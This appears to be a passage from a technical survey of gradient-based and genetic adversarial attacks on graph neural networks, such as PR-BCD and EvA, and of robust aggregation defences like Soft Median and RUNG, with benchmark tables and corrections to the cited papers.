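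They also propose a greedy version, GR-BCD. It spreads the budget evenly over the rounds and, in each round, immediately flips the edges with the largest gradients in the block. It has no learning rate to tune, and the block can be smaller than the total budget. However, it rarely reverses a flip, so an early mistake usually stays in the graph.

### Attacking one node through PageRank

A global attack must hold the whole graph in memory, which was impractical for the 111 million nodes of Papers 100M. Geisler and colleagues therefore attacked single nodes in that graph, using PPRGo, which aggregates only once. This is still difficult because PPRGo uses personalised PageRank scores as its aggregation weights. Changing any edge alters these scores, and the attacker needs the gradient of the new ones.

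The solution is to change only the edges in node $i$'s own row of the adjacency matrix. Let $r_i$ be that row after division by the node's degree. If $i$ has three neighbours, each has a value of 1/3 in $r_i$, and adding a fourth changes all of them to 1/4. No other row changes. The Sherman-Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after such a change, known as a rank-one update, without inverting the matrix again. With $\Pi' = \Pi/\alpha$ and $\tilde r_i$ for the altered row, the new scores are

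$$\tilde{\Pi}_i = \alpha\left(\Pi'_i - \frac{\Pi'_{ii}\, v\,\Pi'}{1+v\,\Pi'_{:i}}\right), \qquad v = (1-\alpha)(r_i-\tilde r_i),$$

where $\Pi'_i$ is row $i$ and $\Pi'_{:i}$ is column $i$. (The paper's printed definition of $v$ omits the factor $-(1-\alpha)$, which the algebra requires.) The formula is differentiable, so PR-BCD can optimise the flip probabilities directly against PPRGo. Since PPRGo keeps only the $k$ highest scores for each node, the cost grows with $b$ times $k$ and does not depend on the size of the graph. After the attack, the authors recomputed the scores on the altered graph and usually found a negligible difference.

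On Papers 100M, the attack used a block of 2,500 edges and less than 3 GB of memory. Thirty rounds of about 15 seconds each, or roughly seven minutes per target, were enough.

For the small graphs and Products, each run targeted 40 nodes that the model had classified correctly: the 10 classified with the highest confidence, the 10 with the lowest and 20 random ones. With a budget of a quarter of each target's edges, the attack changed the prediction of an undefended PPRGo for 32% of targets on Cora ML, 86% on Products and 93% on Papers 100M.

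PR-BCD was also stronger than Nettack against a GCN on Cora ML, where it succeeded against 64% of targets and Nettack against 53% with a budget of half of each target's edges. The two were about equal on Citeseer. PR-BCD had a larger advantage over SGA, an attack that is faster because it searches a small subgraph around the target and uses a simplified model. On arXiv, with a budget of a quarter of the target's edges, PR-BCD succeeded against 92% of targets and SGA against 58%.

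### Are larger graphs more fragile?

These are the results of global attacks on an undefended GCN at ε = 0.1. DICE is a simple baseline that deletes random edges within a class and adds random edges between classes.

| Graph | Clean accuracy | DICE | GR-BCD | PR-BCD | Relative loss under PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 0.827 | 0.809 | 0.622 | 0.645 | 22% |
| Citeseer | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.550 | 0.568 | 21% |
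| PubMed | 0.781 | 0.751 | 0.592 | 0.620 | 21% |
| arXiv | 0.706 | 0.671 | 0.292 | 0.235 | 67% |
| Products | 0.751 | 0.688 | 0.538 | 0.465 | 38% |

The weak results for DICE show that the choice of edges matters far more than their number. GR-BCD did slightly better than PR-BCD on the three small graphs and clearly worse on the two large ones. On Products, changing about 2% of the edges reduced the GCN's accuracy to below 60%, roughly that of a neural network that ignores the edges.

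The two large graphs lost much more accuracy than the small ones, and the local attacks suggest the same trend. Geisler and colleagues take this to suggest that robustness falls as graphs grow, but leave a rigorous study to future work. The loss did not rise steadily with graph size, however. PubMed has seven times as many nodes as Cora ML but lost about the same share of its accuracy, and Products has 14 times as many as arXiv but lost much less. When the authors transferred the PR-BCD edges from the GCN to an undefended PPRGo, the relative loss was 15% on Cora ML, 27% on arXiv and 11% on Products.

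The graphs differ in more than size. The features in Cora ML record words, while those in arXiv are continuous numbers. The GCNs for arXiv and Products had three layers, so false edges could affect nodes further away. The attacker on arXiv also had an easier task, because only the 29% of nodes in the test set counted as targets, while the budget was a share of all edges. Geisler and colleagues estimate that this gave the attacker four times as many changes per target as on the small graphs. Isolating the effect of size would require attacking graphs of different sizes with similar features, degrees and test sets.

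### What the attack cannot guarantee

PR-BCD finds good sets of edges but doesn't guarantee that they are close to the best, so the accuracies in the table are only upper bounds. A certificate would provide a lower bound, but Geisler and colleagues expect even randomized smoothing to be too slow for large graphs. The attack also optimises fractional edges and can lose some of its strength when they are converted to whole ones. It needs an attacker with full knowledge and a model that is at least approximately differentiable.

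*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the upper bounds can be loose. Aleksandar Bojchevski co-wrote both *EvA* and the 2021 paper. *EvA* identifies two problems with gradients. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in an edge's weight, while a real attack changes the weight from 0 to 1 or back. A gradient also treats each edge separately, although two flips that each lower the loss can raise it when combined. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found several such cases for each node they examined in Cora ML.

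EvA replaces gradients with a genetic algorithm. It starts with many random lists of edges to flip, scores each by the accuracy that remains, keeps the best, splices pairs of them together and makes random changes. Since it needs only the model's predictions, it also works on models that are not differentiable, at the price of many more runs of the model. At ε = 0.1 on Cora ML, it lowered a GCN's accuracy to 42%, compared with 59% for PR-BCD. On PubMed the figures were 43% and 56%. (These GCNs did not see the test nodes in training, and the budget was a share of the edges that touch the attacked nodes, so the results are not directly comparable with those of 2021.)

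Part of the gain comes from the objective. A simpler version of the search left accuracy on Cora ML at 77%, and using accuracy itself as the score lowered it to 48%. This supports the 2021 argument that the choice of loss matters, and suggests that even the tanh margin could be improved on. Enlarging PR-BCD's block from 500 to 4 million edges hardly helped, so sampling too few edges was probably not its main weakness in these tests.

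PR-BCD still has the advantage in some cases. It was better than EvA at attacking a single node with one edge, where flips cannot interact. But with up to ten edges, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes in Cora ML, while EvA failed on two. On arXiv with a 1% budget, PR-BCD was slightly stronger than the basic version of EvA, at 66.3% compared with 66.9%. EvA reached 61.1% when Akhondzadeh and colleagues split the target nodes into groups and attacked one group after another. The same change also made PR-BCD much stronger.

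*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* also found PR-BCD strong with a budget of one edge. It made a GCN misclassify 32% of the targets in Cora and 35% in Citeseer, compared with 30% and 28% for Nettack, although Nettack was slightly ahead in the poisoning tests. According to the paper, such rankings depend on the choice of targets, and the usual mix of confident, unconfident and random nodes contains too few nodes with many neighbours, which are harder to attack. The 2021 local experiments used this mix, although their budgets grew with each target's degree.

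### Extensions and use

Graph transformers, which let every node draw on every other node, are hard to attack with gradients because they often encode the graph's structure as whole numbers, such as the length of the shortest path between two nodes. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) made PR-BCD work on five such models by replacing the discrete parts with continuous versions that give the same output on any ordinary graph. One model, for example, learns a separate vector for each node degree. If fractional edges give a node a degree of 3.4, the continuous version mixes 60% of the vector for degree 3 with 40% of the vector for degree 4.

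In most of Foth and colleagues' tests, attacks computed on the transformer itself were stronger than attacks transferred from a GCN. The transferred attack did more damage to the Spectral Attention Network on a dataset of Reddit discussions. Foth and colleagues suggest that their approximation may have added noise to the gradients or made the optimisation harder. On datasets of fake news, where the attacker attaches extra users to a tree of retweets, changing 2% of the edges could halve a model's accuracy. These experiments used small graphs because most graph transformers need memory that grows with the square of the number of nodes.

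The 2026 paper *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* extends PR-BCD to multigraphs, in which two nodes can share several edges, as when one account makes repeated payments to another. An attacker can redirect a payment to a different account, so the block has to sample both edges and the nodes they could connect to.

Researchers also use PR-BCD as a standard test. *Robust Graph Condensation via Classification Complexity Mitigation* (2025) calls it "widely adopted" and uses it to poison training graphs, while *TrustGLM* (2025) applies it to graph models built on language models. *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (2026) uses it to test a defence on the arXiv dataset, where Metattack is too computationally demanding to run.

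PyTorch Geometric, a software library for GNNs, includes PR-BCD and GR-BCD in its experimental package, *torch_geometric.contrib*. It supports global and local attacks, at test time or in training. By default, PR-BCD runs for 125 rounds, a quarter of the number in the 2021 global experiments, and uses a margin loss other than the tanh margin, so the default settings do not reproduce the published attack.

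Some defence papers still use simpler attacks on large graphs. *RGDM* (2026) tests its defence on arXiv and a Reddit network with an improved version of DICE, because Nettack and Metattack do not scale to graphs of that size. In the 2021 experiments, the original DICE did far less damage on arXiv than PR-BCD. Good results against such an attack are therefore weak evidence that a defence would withstand a gradient-based one.

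## Soft Median and how well the defences hold up

Soft Medoid measures the distance between every pair of neighbours, which takes a lot of computation when a node has many neighbours. In 2021 Geisler and colleagues proposed Soft Median, which measures only each neighbour's distance from one central point. This made the defence practical for graphs with millions of nodes. Its robustness depends heavily on whether the attacker computes the false edges on an undefended GCN or on the defended model itself.

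### One central point instead of every pair

The central point is the dimension-wise median $\bar{x}$: the median of the inputs' first coordinates, then of their second coordinates, and so on. For the points (0, 0), (1, 5) and (2, 1) it is (1, 1), which is not one of the inputs. The Soft Median is a weighted mean that favours inputs close to it:

$$t_{\mathrm{SMed}}(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i x_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert \bar{x} - x_i\rVert / (T\sqrt{d})\right)}{\sum_q \exp\left(-\lVert \bar{x} - x_q\rVert / (T\sqrt{d})\right)}$$

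Here $d$ is the number of dimensions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ compensates for distances, which tend to grow as dimensions are added. The temperature $T$ works as it does in Soft Medoid, except that when $T$ is near zero the result is the input closest to $\bar{x}$. Edge weights affect both the median and the final sum.

For $k$ neighbours, Soft Median computes $k$ distances and one median per dimension, so the amount of computation grows linearly with $k$. With the usual limit of 64 neighbours, it computes 64 distances, compared with about 2,000 for Soft Medoid.

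The breakdown point is again 0.5. As long as fewer than half of the inputs are false, each coordinate of the median lies between the smallest and largest clean values. The median therefore stays inside a fixed box around the clean points, and every clean point stays within some distance $R$ of it. A false point at distance $p$ from the median then has a weight of at most

$$\exp\left(\frac{R-p}{T\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

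As with Soft Medoid, the false point's contribution therefore tends to zero as it moves away. Once half of the inputs are false, the attacker can drag the median itself away. (The published proof prints the condition for this limit the wrong way round.)

The Soft Median is still vulnerable to false points near the clean ones. With the clean points 0, 1 and 2 from the Soft Medoid example and $T$ = 1, two false points at 100 move the Soft Median from 1 to about 1.58. Two false points at 3 move it to 2.04, which is slightly less than the Soft Medoid's 2.16 but more than the mean's 1.8.

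Soft Median needs less computation than Soft Medoid and does not seem to lose any certified robustness. Geisler and colleagues repeated the 2020 randomized-smoothing tests, combining each aggregation with GDC. On Cora ML, Soft Median scored 0.66 for added edges with a clean accuracy of 0.833, and Soft Medoid scored 0.64 with 0.814. On Citeseer, Soft Median scored 0.57 for added edges and Soft Medoid scored 0.49.

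### Architecture or aggregation?

Geisler and colleagues built two defended models. Soft Median GDC is a GCN with diffusion and Soft Median aggregation, and Soft Median PPRGo uses the same aggregation in PPRGo's single aggregation step. The table gives accuracy after a global PR-BCD attack at ε = 0.1, with clean accuracy in brackets. The attack used edge changes computed on an undefended GCN.

| Model | Cora ML | PubMed | arXiv | Products |
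|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.645 (0.827) | 0.620 (0.781) | 0.235 (0.706) | 0.465 (0.751) |
| GDC | 0.674 (0.842) | 0.645 (0.781) | 0.297 (0.701) | 0.521 (0.736) |
| Soft Medoid GDC | 0.761 (0.819) | 0.711 (0.774) | 0.460 (0.567) | – |
| Soft Median GDC | 0.752 (0.824) | 0.708 (0.769) | 0.420 (0.666) | 0.580 (0.656) |
| PPRGo | 0.700 (0.826) | 0.658 (0.765) | 0.507 (0.699) | 0.672 (0.757) |
| Soft Median PPRGo | 0.770 (0.821) | 0.692 (0.776) | 0.567 (0.684) | 0.695 (0.749) |

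Under attack on Products, Soft Median PPRGo is far more accurate than a GCN, but most of the difference comes from PPRGo. Replacing the GCN with an undefended PPRGo raises accuracy from 0.465 to 0.672, and adding Soft Median raises it only to 0.695. On arXiv, the same two steps add 0.272 and 0.060. Cora ML is the only dataset where the aggregation contributes more than the architecture.

The GDC models are harder to compare on the large graphs. Geisler and colleagues had to use fewer layers and hidden dimensions for Soft Median GDC to fit it into memory, and this helps explain its low clean accuracy on Products. Soft Medoid GDC had the same problem on arXiv.

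PPRGo's advantage may also come partly from the test, since the attacker chose the edges to fool a GCN. The local attacks avoid this problem because PR-BCD computes them directly on each model. These are the shares of targets whose predictions changed when the attacker could alter a quarter of each target's edges:

| Graph | GCN | PPRGo | Soft Median PPRGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 37.5% | 31.7% | 20.8% |
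| Citeseer | 41.7% | 33.3% | 24.2% |
| Products | 95.0% | 85.8% | 8.3% |
| Papers 100M | – | 92.5% | 32.5% |

When attacked directly on Products, an undefended PPRGo is almost as fragile as a GCN, and nearly all of the protection comes from Soft Median. So the aggregation matters, even though Soft Median contributed little in the global test on Products. PPRGo alone resists edges chosen to attack another model, but on large graphs it offers little protection against an attacker who targets it directly.

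The paper's best-known result needs a correction. Its text says that Soft Median lowers the attacker's success rate on Products from about 90% to 1% at ε = 0.5, and the conclusion repeats the figure. The detailed results in the appendix give 92.5% and 14.2% for PR-BCD. The only value near 1% at that budget is 0.8%, for DICE, the baseline that picks edges at random, and DICE fooled an undefended PPRGo only 25% of the time. A fall from 92.5% to 14.2% is still large. (Some of the paper's captions also say "Soft Medoid" where they mean Soft Median.)

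The temperature needs tuning for each graph. The best values were usually 0.2 or 0.5 on the small graphs, and they increased with graph size. On Papers 100M, a high temperature made the model behave like an undefended PPRGo, while a very low one reduced both accuracy and robustness. Geisler and colleagues recommend tuning an undefended model first, then lowering the temperature until robustness starts to fall or the loss of accuracy becomes unacceptable.

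### Attacking the defended model directly

Geisler and colleagues also ran adaptive global attacks on Soft Median GDC. On Cora ML at ε = 0.1, its accuracy was 0.752 under perturbed edges transferred from a GCN and 0.690 under edges computed on the model itself. A GCN attacked directly had an accuracy of 0.635, so Soft Median GDC's lead was 0.117 in the transfer test and 0.055 in the adaptive one.

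This table gives accuracy on Cora ML when PR-BCD attacks each model directly:

| Budget ε | GCN | GDC | Soft Median GDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.704 | 0.711 | 0.735 |
| 0.1 | 0.635 | 0.645 | 0.690 |
| 0.25 | 0.478 | 0.532 | 0.615 |
| 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.457 | 0.564 |
| 1 | 0.141 | 0.400 | 0.523 |

The choice of adaptive attack also matters. GR-BCD, the greedy version, reduced Soft Median GDC's accuracy to 0.749 at ε = 0.1, only slightly lower than the transferred PR-BCD edges did. Testing with the greedy attack alone would have missed most of the weakness.

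A network that ignores the edges reaches roughly 60% accuracy on Cora ML, and false edges cannot lower that. A defended GNN is worth using only while it does better. The GCN falls below 60% at an attack budget ε between 0.1 and 0.25, and Soft Median GDC between 0.25 and 0.5. Soft Median thus extends the range of attacks under which the graph is useful, but at large budgets the defender would do better to discard the edges.

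The diffusion step limited these attacks to small graphs. An adaptive global attacker needs gradients through the PageRank scores of a large share of the nodes at once. Geisler and colleagues knew of no efficient way to compute these gradients, so they inverted the full matrix, which takes time proportional to $n^3$ and memory proportional to $n^2$. Leaving out the diffusion would have made Soft Median much less robust. All the global results for defended models on arXiv and Products therefore come from transfer attacks, and the adaptive attacks at that scale are local.

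### A harder test of seven defences

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) examined how much the usual tests overstate robustness. They sorted 49 published defences into categories and selected seven before running any experiments. The seven included Soft Median GDC, SVD GCN, Jaccard GCN and RGCN. They designed attacks for each defence using full knowledge of how it works. They also tuned both the defences and an undefended GCN, so that poor settings would not put either at a disadvantage.

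The tests used Cora ML and Citeseer with five random splits. Global attackers could change up to 15% of all edges. Local attackers could change up to twice as many edges as the target node had. Each split had 120 targets, with between one and 25 neighbours. At every budget, Mujkanovic and colleagues kept the strongest result from several attacks, including attacks transferred from the other defences. For global attacks, they measured robustness as the area between a model's accuracy curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores edges.

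Robustness was on average 40% lower under the adaptive attacks than under the usual non-adaptive ones. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN. SVD GCN's accuracy on Cora ML fell below 24% with only 2% of the edges changed. The first working attack on SVD GCN took about three days to develop, and the one on Jaccard GCN took about half an hour.

Soft Median GDC kept some advantage, though only in some settings and by less than the original results suggested. The only other defence to keep any was GRAND, which trains on randomly altered features. Mujkanovic and colleagues lowered the 2021 estimate for Soft Median further by making its gradients more useful to an attacker. The model normally measures the median's distance only to actual neighbours, so its gradients carry no distance information about unconnected nodes. During the attack, they measured the distance to every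 node and dropped the step that keeps only the 64 heaviest edges. They also started the search from edges that had worked against a GCN, then tested the resulting attack on the unmodified defence.

The successful attacks deleted more edges than those on a GCN, and local attackers tended to connect the target to nodes with more similar features. Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest that this similarity keeps the aggregation from treating the new neighbours as outliers. The example with false points at 3 shows the same weakness.

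The estimate for Soft Median may still be too favourable because Mujkanovic and colleagues did not test it against the local attack that was most effective overall. That attack is a brute-force search that tries each possible edge change near the target and keeps the most damaging one. They did not run it on Soft Median because they would have had to recompute the PageRank scores for every trial.

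They also used PR-BCD for one adaptive test on arXiv, against a version of Jaccard GCN that compares continuous features by the angle between them. This defence gave some protection against transferred edges, but did slightly worse than an ordinary GCN when attacked directly. This suggests that the problem with transfer tests also occurs on larger graphs.

### Ignoring distant neighbours altogether

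Hou and colleagues confirmed that Soft Median was among the stronger existing defences under adaptive attack. They also argued that estimators like Soft Median accumulate some bias with every false edge, and proposed a replacement, RUNG, based on that argument.

The difference lies in how strongly a neighbour pulls on a node's vector. If $y$ is the distance between the two vectors, minimising squared distances gives a pull proportional to $y$, so the most distant neighbours have the most influence. Minimising plain distances gives every neighbour the same pull, however far away it is. RUNG uses a penalty that levels off at a threshold $\gamma$:

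$$\rho_\gamma(y) = \begin{cases} y - \dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & \text{if } y < \gamma \\[4pt] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & \text{if } y \ge \gamma \end{cases}$$

Its slope at distance $y$, which sets the pull, is $1 - y/\gamma$ up to the threshold $\gamma$ and zero beyond it. With $\gamma = 2$, a neighbour at distance 0.5 has a pull of 0.75, and one at distance 1.5 has a pull of 0.25. A neighbour at distance 3 has none, so the model in effect deletes the edge to it. RUNG first computes a vector from each node's own features, then applies ten of these aggregation layers, each of which also draws the result back towards that first vector.

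The table shows accuracy in percent on Cora ML under adaptive attacks. Local budgets are shares of the target node's edges, and global budgets are shares of all edges in the graph. "RUNG, no threshold" is RUNG with plain distances.

| Attack | Edges ignored | GCN | Soft Median | RUNG, no threshold | RUNG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, 20% | 72.6 | 40.7 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 75.3 |
| Local, 100% | 72.6 | 2.7 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 70.7 |
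| Local, 150% | 72.6 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 22.0 | 69.3 |
| Global, 10% | 65.0 | 69.6 | 75.5 | 74.3 | 75.7 |
| Global, 20% | 65.0 | 60.9 | 69.5 | 68.1 | 71.8 |
| Global, 40% | 65.0 | 48.4 | 58.1 | 59.8 | 65.1 |

Under a global attack on 10% of the edges, Soft Median and RUNG perform about equally well, and both do clearly better than a GCN. RUNG's advantage appears at large attack budgets, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge. The version of RUNG without a threshold behaves much like Soft Median, so the threshold probably explains most of the gain.

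Soft Median's accuracy falls sharply between local budgets of 100% and 150%, which fits its breakdown point. At 150%, the attacker adds 1.5 false edges for each genuine one, so most of the node's neighbours are false and the median follows them. RUNG compares each neighbour with the node itself, so it does not depend on a genuine majority in the same way.

Even RUNG gains little from the graph under heavy attack. In the local tests, it performs slightly worse than the network that ignores edges once the attacker can change as many edges as the target node has. In the global test, the two perform equally well at a 40% budget. RUNG is thus robust at large budgets mainly because it falls back on each node's own features.

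### Adversarial training

Another defence, adversarial training, attacks the current model at each training step and trains on the altered graph. The abstract of the 2020 Soft Medoid paper said that this did not seem to make GNNs more robust to structure attacks. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) found that it can, with a more suitable model and a fairer test.

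Earlier tests were flawed because the clean graph used in training included the test nodes. A defender could store that graph and substitute it for the attacked one. Gosch and colleagues proved that this gives perfect robustness with no loss of accuracy, even though the model has not learned to resist attacks. They also found that most of the gains in an earlier study of adversarial training came from self-training, in which a first model labels the unlabelled nodes of the clean graph and a second model trains on those labels. Adversarial training without self-training sometimes reduced robustness.

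They therefore kept the validation and test nodes out of training. They also replaced the fixed aggregation of a GCN with a learnable one:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\, \hat{A}^k H\right)$$

$H$ holds a vector computed from each node's own features, and $\hat{A}^k H$ spreads these vectors over $k$ steps. Training sets the coefficients $\gamma_k$. If only $\gamma_0$ is nonzero, the model ignores the edges. If the coefficients follow personalised PageRank, it becomes APPNP. The model can therefore learn how much to rely on the graph when some of its edges are false.

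On Cora ML, this combination lost about a quarter as much accuracy under attack as the same model with standard training. Gosch and colleagues report that it performs as well as the best existing defences, so the doubts raised in 2020 applied to the methods used then, not to adversarial training in general.

They also question the budgets used in global attacks. On Cora ML, 5% of the edges amounts to 798 changes, while the average node has fewer than six neighbours. Without a limit per node, an attacker can replace a node's entire neighbourhood, and the node's original label may then no longer make sense. Their attack LR-BCD adds a limit per node to PR-BCD's limit for the whole graph. The global attacks of 2021 had no limit per node, so some of the damage they did may come from replacing neighbourhoods in this way.

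### Tests in 2026

Researchers still disagree about how to test defences. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* reports more than 453,000 experiments with seven attacks and eight defences, but leaves out attacks designed around a particular defence, on the grounds that real attackers rarely know which defence they face. One defence, GNNGuard, removes edges between nodes with dissimilar vectors. On Cora, PR-BCD attacks computed on another model and limited to one edge change per target fooled GNNGuard 8% of the time and a GCN 32%.

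GNNGuard looked much weaker when Hou and colleagues attacked it directly. With a budget of 20% of each target's edges on Cora ML, its accuracy was 44.0%, compared with 40.7% for a GCN. Their test and the benchmark used different targets and budgets, so this is not a controlled comparison. The benchmark found only marginal differences between the transferred and direct versions of PR-BCD. However, an attack adapted to a particular defence can be stronger than a standard attack run directly on the defended model. Mujkanovic and colleagues had to change how they computed GNNGuard's gradients before the attack worked well.

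*GPromptShield* (2026) attributes such failures to most defences' reliance on a particular property of false edges, which an informed attacker can avoid. The Soft Medoid paper had already criticised SVD GCN and Jaccard GCN for this weakness.

Some newer papers include their own adaptive test. *RGDM*, which adds synthetic graph structure before training, describes the usual procedure as attacking the graph first and defending it afterwards. It also tests the reverse order, letting Metattack change 25% of the edges after the synthetic structure is added. The model still did better with the defence than without it, but this test adapts only when the attack happens, and the attack itself is standard.
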